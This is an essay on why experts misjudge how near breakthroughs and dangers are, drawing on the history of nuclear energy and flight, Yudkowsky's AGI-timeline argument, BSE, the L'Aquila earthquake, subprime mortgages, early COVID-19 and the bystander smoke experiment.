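But Rutherford also told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". He had no obvious reason to mislead Smithells. Badash and colleagues find it hard to say whether his approach to Hankey reflected a real intuition or idle chatter. Jenkin's reading seems possible but unproven. If Jenkin is right, the public could not have learned what Rutherford believed by listening to him.

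Nobody has suggested that other physicists had such a motive, and many agreed with him. I. I. Rabi of Columbia University agreed in the press that week. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a rival accelerator, disagreed and called it "purely a matter of marksmanship", but better marksmanship did not solve the problem. H. H. Sheldon of New York University came closer when he refused to believe that physicists had already discovered all the fundamental principles.

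### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he was waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row when he saw a way round Rutherford's arithmetic, though historians dispute the exact timing. If an atom of some element released two neutrons when split by one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them, and the reaction supplies its own, so nobody has to spend energy accelerating particles. Starting with one neutron, about 81 doublings would produce as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

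This story has also grown in the retelling. When Szilard had the idea at the kerb, he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction, so he had not yet invented the atomic bomb. The patent he applied for in 1934 mostly describes reactions that would not have worked, some of them involving clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. For a time he favoured beryllium, misled by an error in the published mass of helium. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic, with fair reason given the evidence in 1934. Still, he thought the idea dangerous enough to assign the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret.

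The element was uranium. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded it with neutrons in the mid-1930s and thought they were making new, heavier elements. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, which is about half as heavy as uranium, among the products, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. Physicists had been causing fission for years without recognising it, just as Darwin had walked among the traces of glaciers without noticing them. The first chain reaction followed in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

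Rutherford's narrow claim is still correct, since nobody has obtained useful power by firing protons at lithium. The mistake was to infer from "no method we know of works" that "no method will work for a very long time". Newspaper readers made that inference, and Rutherford did too if Eve's text is accurate. It assumes that physicists already knew every method worth considering, but in 1933 they had known about the neutron for only a year. Newcomb's error was worse, because known materials turned out to be good enough for flight.

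### Why distance is hard to judge

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, offers an explanation of such mistakes. He suspected that AI researchers who said human-level AI was decades away were really estimating how long it would take with the tools they had. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. But the tools change. When he asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before a single graduate could reproduce any such result in a week, the most common answer was five years.

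He also argues that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts have only average knowledge of the field. Good examples are Newcomb, who seems not to have considered gliding, and any physicist outside the secret project who still thought in 1942 that nuclear energy was fifty years off, while Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wilbur Wright was as well informed as anyone when he was pessimistic about flight in 1901, and so was Fermi when he thought a chain reaction unlikely in 1939. Being at the frontier seems to have given them months of warning rather than many years.

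Yudkowsky points out that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. People correctly said that flight was decades off, and kept saying so after it had stopped being true. An expert's failure to see a method is therefore little evidence that a breakthrough is far off (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), unless the expert would have seen a method had the breakthrough been near.

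Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. He wanted to find out whether their confidence was based on any model of progress. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years.

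Within months a program reached about 70%, though Yudkowsky himself said the forecast had not failed. Language models passed 90% in 2019, around the time the two years ran out or soon after. A correct forecast that something won't happen within two years can therefore give almost no warning that it will happen in the year after.

The experts' silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thinks. He reasons that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two. But he asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires knowing the exact limit of what researchers could soon do. An expert can be sure that a major breakthrough is more than ten years away without knowing that limit. The question is still a good one, because an expert who can't name even a moderately impressive feat that is more than two years away shouldn't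 give a precise estimate of when a major breakthrough will come.

### Experts who said "soon"

Many experts have predicted breakthroughs too early, which they would rarely do if they judged distance only by how hard the work felt. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Neither goal was close when its deadline passed.

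Both men knew their fields well. Simon had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems, and had seen machines quickly master things that people find difficult. Bhabha knew that fusion worked, because it powered the hydrogen bomb, and could say in outline what a reactor had to do. But researchers had hardly begun to meet the worst difficulties. Seeing how to do something is therefore also an unreliable guide to how far off it is. Yudkowsky's point that the feeling is the same at every distance extends to these cases, but his point about today's tools does not, since Simon's tools were far poorer than those of 2017.

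Nuclear energy also had premature optimists. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In January 1933, eight months before Rutherford's speech, remarks by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force." Badash and colleagues trace about three decades of such forecasts up to 1933, and Rutherford was reacting against them.

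Early aviation forecasts also erred in both directions. In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur Wright (1908) recalled that two years earlier three aviation pioneers working in France had wrongly predicted that the country would surpass the Wrights within three months. He held to his own prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. That September the French pilot Léon Delagrange stayed in the air for almost half an hour, according to Historic Wings (2016), though French machines still turned clumsily and he conceded that the Wrights had won. Whether Wilbur's forecast failed depends on what counts as a solution. In November he told an audience in Paris that his error of 1901 had made him refrain from all prediction ever since.

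The table adds two forecasts about flight, both from Aviation Quotations, and one about nuclear energy by the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, which Badash and colleagues report.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph de Lalande, French Academy, 1782 | People cannot possibly rise into the air and float there | A balloon carried two men over Paris in 1783 |
| George Cayley, aviation pioneer, 1809 | Families will soon travel more safely by air than by water | The first powered flight came 94 years later |
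| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | No flight for 50 years | Flight in 2 years |
| Three aviation pioneers in France, about 1906 | France will surpass the Wrights within 3 months | It had not after 2 years |
| J. B. S. Haldane, 1924 | Usable nuclear energy will come after travel to the Moon | Chain reaction in 1942, Moon landing in 1969 |
| Homi Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion within 20 years | Not achieved by 1975 |
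| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do all human work within 20 years | Not achieved by 1985 |

### Bias or wide error

No such list can show which error is more common, because people remember these forecasts for being wrong. If someone had predicted every New Year's Day from 1809 to 1903 that powered flight was more than ten years away, they would have been right 85 times and wrong 10 times. Collectors of foolish quotations would have kept only the last ten predictions, even though the forecaster knew the same amount in 1850 as in 1900.

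Systematic studies avoid some of this, but they have their own bias. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Predictions that something will happen by a certain date can be wrong only by being too early, so this result is weak evidence that forecasters generally expect breakthroughs too soon. Lists of things experts declared impossible have the opposite limitation, because they can show only excessive pessimism. A fair test would need dated forecasts both that technologies would arrive and that they would not, for technologies chosen before anyone knew which would succeed.

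Forecasts of human-level AI come a little closer to this, because for decades people have predicted when it will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95, and over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast, whenever it was made. An estimate that stays the same as the years pass is hardly a measurement of how far off the technology is. The early forecasters therefore erred towards "soon", whereas Yudkowsky thought his panel, later and in the same field, erred towards "far off".

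Wording alone can shift expert estimates by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for a 2017 study that Yudkowsky cites. Asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the researchers said in 121 years. A random subset, asked instead about every *task*, said in 44 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the first date should not be later than the second, but it was 77 years later.

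The evidence therefore fits wide errors in both directions better than a general bias towards "far off". An expert's situation may still create a bias. Experts who struggle daily with an obstacle may overestimate how long it will take to overcome, as Wilbur Wright did, and those fresh from a first success may underestimate the obstacles they have not yet met, as Simon did. An outsider can sometimes tell which situation an expert is in, but that is a reason to widen the range of dates and perhaps shift it somewhat, not to assume that every breakthrough predicted to be decades away is imminent.

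Some forecasters did better by claiming less. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would certainly gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. It took about twenty years. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau answered that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction in which neutrons released further neutrons, "one is all set". He gave no date, but when physicists found in 1939 that uranium does this, anyone who remembered his answer could have known that nuclear energy was possible.

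## When experts said there was little danger

Newcomb and Rutherford doubted that something could be done at all. Experts who face a new disease or a run of earth tremors usually accept that a disaster is possible, but say that it will be small or that the authorities have it under control. Inquiries, courts and official records have documented several such reassurances. Some were wrong forecasts, and others were sound forecasts that officials worded badly. In some cases, people mistook a lack of evidence of danger for evidence that there was none.

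### BSE and British beef

In November 1986 British vets identified a new, fatal brain disease of cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy or BSE. It spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. Nobody knew whether people could catch the disease from beef.

A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to endanger people. Its main reason was that sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, and people had eaten those sheep without apparent harm. The working party thought BSE was probably scrapie in a new host. It added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

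In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a cat that had died in Bristol. No cat had ever been known to catch scrapie, so BSE could apparently infect species that scrapie could not, and scrapie in sheep was a poorer guide to the danger from BSE than it had seemed. But officials reassured the public more firmly than before. The chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds, wanted infected herds slaughtered and warned that the country might lose a generation.

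On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. The human form, variant CJD, had killed 178 people in the UK by February 2025, according to the national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025). Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the last was in 2016. Lacey was right about the danger but far wrong about its possible size. Specialists could not estimate the size either. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the deaths so far were compatible with an eventual total between 63 and 136,000.

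A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips spent more than two years on the case. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction", but their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. The full report adds that people kept citing the Southwood report as if it had established scientifically that the risk was remote, when it had offered a provisional opinion.

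Telling people that beef was safe also weakened the measures meant to protect them. From November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle tissues from human food, in case they could spread the disease. But it did not tell the public, or those carrying out and enforcing the ban, that human lives might be at risk. A slaughterhouse worker who believed that beef was safe anyway had little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. The inquiry found that this belief had made enforcement less rigorous.

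The 1989 forecast was wrong but defensible, and the inquiry judged that most of those responsible up to 1996 "emerge with credit". Officials later made a worse error by dropping the working party's caveat and becoming more confident as the analogy behind the forecast grew weaker.

### L'Aquila

Small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, from January 2009. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, issued several earthquake predictions based on measurements of radon gas, and some people left their towns as a result. At least two of the predictions were false alarms, according to *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013). After the earthquake, Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, chaired an international commission that advised the Italian government on short-term earthquake forecasting.

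A stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March. Physics World reports that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, then called a meeting of its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, for the next day. In a wiretapped conversation before the meeting, Bertolaso told a local official that the aim was to "reassure the public" and that it would be "more of a media operation". He said the experts would explain that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy that could otherwise produce a damaging earthquake.

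Seismologists reject this theory, partly because small tremors release too little energy. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,800 times as much as one of magnitude 4. A hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would release less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that followed. Tremors also tend to set off further tremors, so a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely.

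According to the geoscience magazine Eos, the experts concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. They did not endorse the theory in their conclusions. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had already recorded an interview in which he said, "The scientific community tells us there is no danger", and gave the release of energy as the reason.

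Late in the evening of 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock frightened the city. People in the region usually spend the night outdoors after such a shock. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and nine-year-old daughter, but he remembered official statements that each tremor made a big one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. A few hours later, the large earthquake destroyed their building and killed his wife and daughter. It killed 309 people in all.

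Jordan estimates that the swarm may have raised the chance of a large earthquake as much as a hundredfold above the long-term average. Even so, an alarm a week before the earthquake would have been more than a hundred times as likely to be false as true. For example, if the swarm raised the chance of a large earthquake in a given week from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, an expert who said that nothing would happen would be right 499 times out of 500, but would conceal a hundredfold increase in danger.

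The authorities had let Giuliani's predictions draw them into answering a yes-or-no question, whether a larger earthquake was coming. Jordan thought they should have told people that the danger had risen and how to prepare. Instead, their reassurances came across as an "anti-alarm", a categorical statement that there would be no large earthquake. The commission had said that nobody could treat a series of small tremors as "a sure predictor of a strong event". This is true, but it means only that a strong earthquake was not certain, and a family deciding where to sleep needs to know whether one has become more likely.

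Giuliani did no better. In late March he warned of an earthquake at Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away, and Jordan knows of no hard evidence that he told the public or any authority to expect the one on 6 April. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) reviews the search for warning signs such as radon and finds no reliable method of short-term prediction. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and seldom record how often the supposed sign appears when no earthquake follows. Boettiger and Hastings found a similar bias in studies of collapsing populations.

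In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. The charge was that they had assessed and communicated the risk badly, though scientific societies had protested since the indictments that prosecutors were punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. According to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the trial court held that the defendants had given the public "incomplete, imprecise information" and that this was the main, if not the only, reason the victims had stayed at home.

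On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved this causal link, that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's words, and that what they had said at the meeting was correct. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, one of the scientists, Giulio Selvaggi, told the court he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. In November 2014 the appeal judges acquitted all six scientists. They reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

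The final verdicts distinguish between a sound but incomplete forecast and an official's false account of it. The people of L'Aquila could not easily tell the two apart, because De Bernardinis attributed his mistake to "the scientific community". It is also hard to know whether the reassurance kept people indoors. Vittorini's account is persuasive evidence that it did for one family, but other people may have stayed in because the night was cold or because weeks of tremors had done no harm.

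### Subprime mortgages

By early 2007 many Americans with poor credit records were failing to repay their "subprime" mortgages, and some of the firms that had lent to them were collapsing. Ben Bernanke, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in March that the effect on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". In May he said he did not expect significant spillovers. In July he cited estimates that losses on subprime loans would total between $50 billion and $100 billion. American shares were then worth roughly $20 trillion, so an ordinary daily fall of half a percent would have reduced their value by about as much as the higher estimate.

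Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, had described in August 2005 how a loss might grow. He was speaking at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, where central bankers meet every summer, and his paper was called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investment managers earn more when their returns beat those of their rivals.
2. One way to raise returns is to take on risks that seldom materialise but are severe when they do, much as an insurer against earthquakes makes steady profits until there is one.
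3. Managers who fear falling behind copy one another, so many of them take the same risk.
4. Banks keep some of this risk themselves. If it materialises, they may doubt one another's solvency and stop lending to one another.

The financial system can therefore look safer in normal years while a rare disaster becomes more likely. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied from the audience that the paper's premise was "largely misguided". Rajan gave no date and did not single out subprime mortgages, so his paper was a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast of the crisis.

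In August 2007 lenders began to refuse short-term credit to banks and funds that might be holding bad mortgages, because they could not tell which ones were. A severe recession and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that the prospective losses on subprime loans were not large enough on their own to explain the crisis, and that the main causes were weaknesses in the financial system and gaps in the government's powers to respond. By this account, he had considered the size of the losses but misjudged how vulnerable the financial system was to them.

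This forecast was wrong but apparently sincere. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after five years. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz analysed them and found that Fed officials were slow to see the danger in private as well. The officials discussed house prices, lending and the wider economy, but the macroeconomic theory they relied on gave them little help in connecting the three. Like the classical economists who overlooked coal, they had most of the facts but lacked a framework that would have shown them the danger.

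### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of a new coronavirus in Wuhan. Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters the same day that limited transmission was possible, especially within families. The two statements are consistent, but the first sounds much more reassuring.

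Three days later Natsuko Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London published an estimate of the outbreak's size based on travellers. China had reported 41 cases in Wuhan, and other countries had found three infected people who had come from there. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served a population of 19 million. If an infected person could travel for about ten days before doctors detected the case, the chance of that person's turning up abroad was

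3,300 ÷ 19,000,000 × 10 ≈ 0.0017

Three cases abroad therefore implied more than 1,700 in Wuhan (3 ÷ 0.0017). With only three cases, the estimate was very uncertain, and the researchers gave a range from about 400 to 4,500. But even the bottom of the range was ten times the official count, and contact with animals at one market could not easily explain that many infections. The researchers advised against ruling out sustained spread between people, and on 20 January the Chinese authorities confirmed that people were infecting one another.

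For several weeks afterwards, health agencies in Europe and the United States described the risk to their own populations as low. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually said that the *immediate* risk to the general public was low, which was true, since the country had few known cases. But in an epidemic that doubles every week, a low risk can become 250 times as high in eight weeks. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on 29 February that Americans did not yet need to change their daily habits, but that this could change. Listeners who remembered only the first part of his statement mistook a description of the current risk for a forecast.

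Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, had already broken with this tone on 25 February, when she told reporters that spread within the country was now a question of when rather than if, and that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Schools across the country were closing within three weeks.

An independent panel that reviewed the Covid-19 response for the WHO in 2021 called February 2020 "a lost month". It also thought the WHO could have advised countries in January to assume the virus was spreading between people unless shown otherwise, given what was known about related viruses.

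The agencies had some reasons for restraint. Countries had contained the related SARS virus in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. After the influenza pandemic that the WHO declared in 2009 turned out fairly mild, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. In mid-January 2020 it was reasonable to think the outbreak might end as SARS had, but it was no longer reasonable by late February, when there were outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea.

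### No evidence of danger and evidence of no danger

"There is no evidence that X is dangerous" may mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors about this in a 1995 article, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Many medical trials that find no significant benefit from a treatment are too small to detect one. In 1978, Jennie Freiman and colleagues re-examined 71 such trials and found that 50 of them had a more than 10% chance of missing a treatment that improved outcomes by half.

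Bayes' rule shows how reassuring it should be to find nothing. If the search never finds a danger that is not there, then

odds of danger after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − chance that the search would have found it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger exists. If a search had a 95% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 47%, and people have learned almost nothing from the search. Astronomers can reassure us about giant asteroids near the Earth because their surveys would have found any.

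In 1990 there were no known human cases of BSE, but variant CJD, the human form of the disease, can take ten years or more to produce symptoms. Even if thousands of people had already been infected, doctors would probably not yet have seen a case. The evidence about scrapie was much better, because people had eaten infected sheep for two centuries and would probably have noticed a danger. The mistake was to treat this good evidence that scrapie was harmless to people as evidence that BSE was harmless too.

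Similarly, the WHO's statement of 14 January was only as informative as the search behind it. If doctors look for a disease mainly among people connected with a particular market, they will find few patients who caught it elsewhere, even if it spreads easily. To judge a claim of "no evidence", a listener can ask how the experts looked and what they would have expected to find by now if the danger were real.

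### Reluctance to seem alarmist

The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that his colleagues were understating how fast the ice sheets might melt. He suggested that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about failing to warn of a real danger, because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) developed the idea in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They argue that scientists value restraint, objectivity and scepticism, and associate drama with emotion and error. Scientists may therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one.

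To test this, Brysse and colleagues compared past projections with what happened, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Sea level is one of the clearest cases. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate for the period had been less than 2.

The pattern has exceptions. In 1990 the IPCC expected the world to warm by about 0.3°C per decade, but the actual rate over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than it had assumed. A few projections from one science also can't show how common the bias is among experts. And caution about dramatic claims is partly justified, since dramatic events are rare and predicting one requires strong evidence. Caution becomes a bias when experts have already allowed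 for that rarity and then tone down their conclusions again before publishing.

Advisers on BSE seem to have done this. According to The Independent, the Phillips report says that a committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" to avoid alarming the public, and finds that this had happened repeatedly. The newspaper also quotes the report as saying of many in authority that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen." A listener could correct for watered-down assessments by assuming that experts are more worried than they sound, but this would not help with experts who themselves believe there is less danger than the evidence suggests.

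The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and other industrial hazards on which action was delayed, as it was with asbestos. It concludes that there was usually enough evidence to act much earlier.

This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it may seem, because the agency chose most of its cases as examples of unheeded warnings. It also looked for precautions that proved unnecessary and judged them much rarer.

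### Fear of panic

Officials often play down a danger because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists have looked for such panics since the 1950s and seldom found them, as Lee Clarke (2002) explains in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* In fires, earthquakes and bombings, people mostly stay with those they know, help strangers and leave in reasonable order. In the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, about 99% of the people below the floors hit by the aircraft survived. John Drury and colleagues (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies for *Everyone for themselves?* and heard far more about cooperation than about selfishness. Survivors can't speak for those who died, and may prefer to remember people behaving well, but other kinds of studies have found similar results.

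The feared reaction at L'Aquila would have been fairly harmless. Local people had a sensible custom of sleeping in a car or a square after a strong tremor, and at least one family abandoned it because they were reassured.

A central banker who foresees a crisis has a better reason to stay silent than a health official or a seismologist, because a warning could start a bank run. When other depositors are withdrawing their money, each depositor has good reason to do the same, and together they can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, learned that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Officials said that the bank was solvent, but customers queued for days and withdrew about £1 billion on the first day. These reassurances had little effect until the government guaranteed deposits, after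 which the queues ended.

False alarms can do harm even when nobody panics. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, for every 100,000 people who received it. The officials had a serious reason to act, but the harm shows that experts need to justify warnings as much as reassurances.

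### Safety near the consensus

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." *Herd Behavior and Investment*, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), explains why this might be so. If able forecasters all pick up the same faint signal about the future, while poor ones pick up only noise, the able ones will tend to agree with one another. Employers who can't observe ability directly will then treat agreement as a sign of it. A forecaster who privately expects a crisis may therefore do best to repeat what the others say, because employers can blame a shared mistake on a misleading signal but will see a forecaster who is wrong alone as incompetent.

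Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found the expected pattern among stock analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts that differed from the consensus, and they made fewer such forecasts. Something similar may have happened at the IMF. Its evaluators reported in 2011 that some senior staff thought strong contrarian views could ruin a career. They also reported that Rajan's warning had not influenced the organisation's main publications, although he was its chief economist.

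But forecasters can also stay near the consensus because it is usually more accurate than they are. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied economists who took part in a regular Wall Street Journal survey. Those who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes were less accurate on average than the others, because people who often make extreme forecasts will occasionally be right. So having foreseen the last crisis is a poor reason to believe someone about the next one. Rajan's warning deserved attention because he explained how a crisis could happen, and others could have checked his explanation at the time.

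### Advisers with another job

Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for the farming industry and for the safety of much of what it produced. The BSE Inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of protecting farmers at the expense of consumers, though many people suspected it of doing so. This dual role still did damage, because people who doubted the ministry's motives had no independent body to turn to. The government set up a separate Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis, according to the trade publication Just Food.

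An adviser with no commercial interest can also have conflicting duties. In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, and that a shortage would endanger health workers. The risk of a shortage was a good reason to leave masks to hospitals, but it implied that masks protected the people who worked there, which made his claim that they were ineffective hard to believe. In April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. Adams could have asked people to leave masks to those who needed them most without saying something about their effectiveness that the evidence did not support.

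Jordan thinks that the authorities at L'Aquila confused two roles. Scientists should estimate how probable an earthquake is, and officials should decide what to do about it, weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of failing to warn of a real earthquake. Bertolaso had called the scientists together to support a message he had already chosen. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection recommended a panel of independent experts. Jordan adds that authorities should publish probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during a swarm, so that people learn what the numbers mean before they need them.

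Separating the roles has a drawback, because officials who run a system often know things about it that outsiders do not. It also would not have helped much with subprime mortgages, where the Federal Reserve's private forecasts were wrong too. But it does address what went wrong at L'Aquila. By 2014 Italian seismologists were testing a system that routinely calculates earthquake probabilities for the whole country, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Almost all the probabilities on the sample map for the first week of that year are very small.

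## How calm spreads in a group, and whether an alarm would break it

People reassure one another even when nobody makes a forecast. Someone who notices a possible danger usually checks how others are reacting and, if they seem calm, concludes that probably nothing is wrong. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley measured how strong this effect can be in *Group inhibition of bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968).

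### The smoke-filled room

Male students at Columbia University came for an interview about student life and sat in a waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. After a few minutes, whitish smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of first noticing it. By the fourth minute, the smoke was thick enough to blur vision and make breathing unpleasant.

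| In the waiting room | Sample | Smoke reported |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | by 18 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | by 1 student (10%) |
| Three students | 8 groups (24 students) | in 3 groups (38%) |

Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three students. A group should report smoke more often than a student alone, since only one member has to get up. If each student behaved as if alone, each would have a 25% chance of staying silent. The chance that all three stayed silent would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1 in 64, so someone should report the smoke in over 98% of groups.

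The samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the result. Even if only half of all students would report smoke when alone, someone should report it in seven out of eight groups, and the probability of a report from three or fewer of the eight groups would be about 1 in 800. If each student had only about a one in seven chance of acting, 38% of groups would report it.

Many of the students who stayed said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, in different groups, had suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They did not say that they had feared a fire and been too embarrassed to leave.

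### Pluralistic ignorance

Latané and Darley's explanation is that the students misread one another. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, a state in which each person privately doubts but takes the others' outward calm as evidence that all is well. It develops in steps:

1. Several people notice a sign that might or might not mean danger, and none of them is sure.
2. Each keeps a calm face while checking how the others react.
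3. Each sees only calm faces and infers that the others have judged the sign harmless.
4. Each becomes less worried and stays put, which makes the others calmer still.

Suppose three people see the smoke and each thinks a fire is as likely as not. Each assumes that the others are three times as likely to look calm if there is no fire as if there is one. Seeing two calm faces then lowers each person's odds of a fire from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. But if everybody looks calm at this stage whatever they think, calm faces are no evidence either way, so all three have become confident that there is no fire when they should have stayed at 50%.

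Fear of looking foolish is different from pluralistic ignorance, although it can cause the second step. People with this fear may stay seated because others are watching while still believing there is a fire, whereas in pluralistic ignorance they come to believe there isn't one.

People may also believe in the danger but leave it to somebody else to act, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes another 1968 experiment, in which Darley and Latané isolated this effect. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard one speaker, actually a recording, have what sounded like an epileptic seizure. They could not see how anyone else reacted, so calm faces could not mislead them. Yet only 31% of those who thought four others were listening went for help before the recording ended, compared with 85% of those who thought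 they were the only listener.

The remedies differ too. *Bystander Apathy* repeats the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice that a person in need of help should point to one bystander and ask that person. This counters diffusion of responsibility by making one person responsible. In the smoke-filled room, someone saying "I think that might be a fire" would have been more useful.

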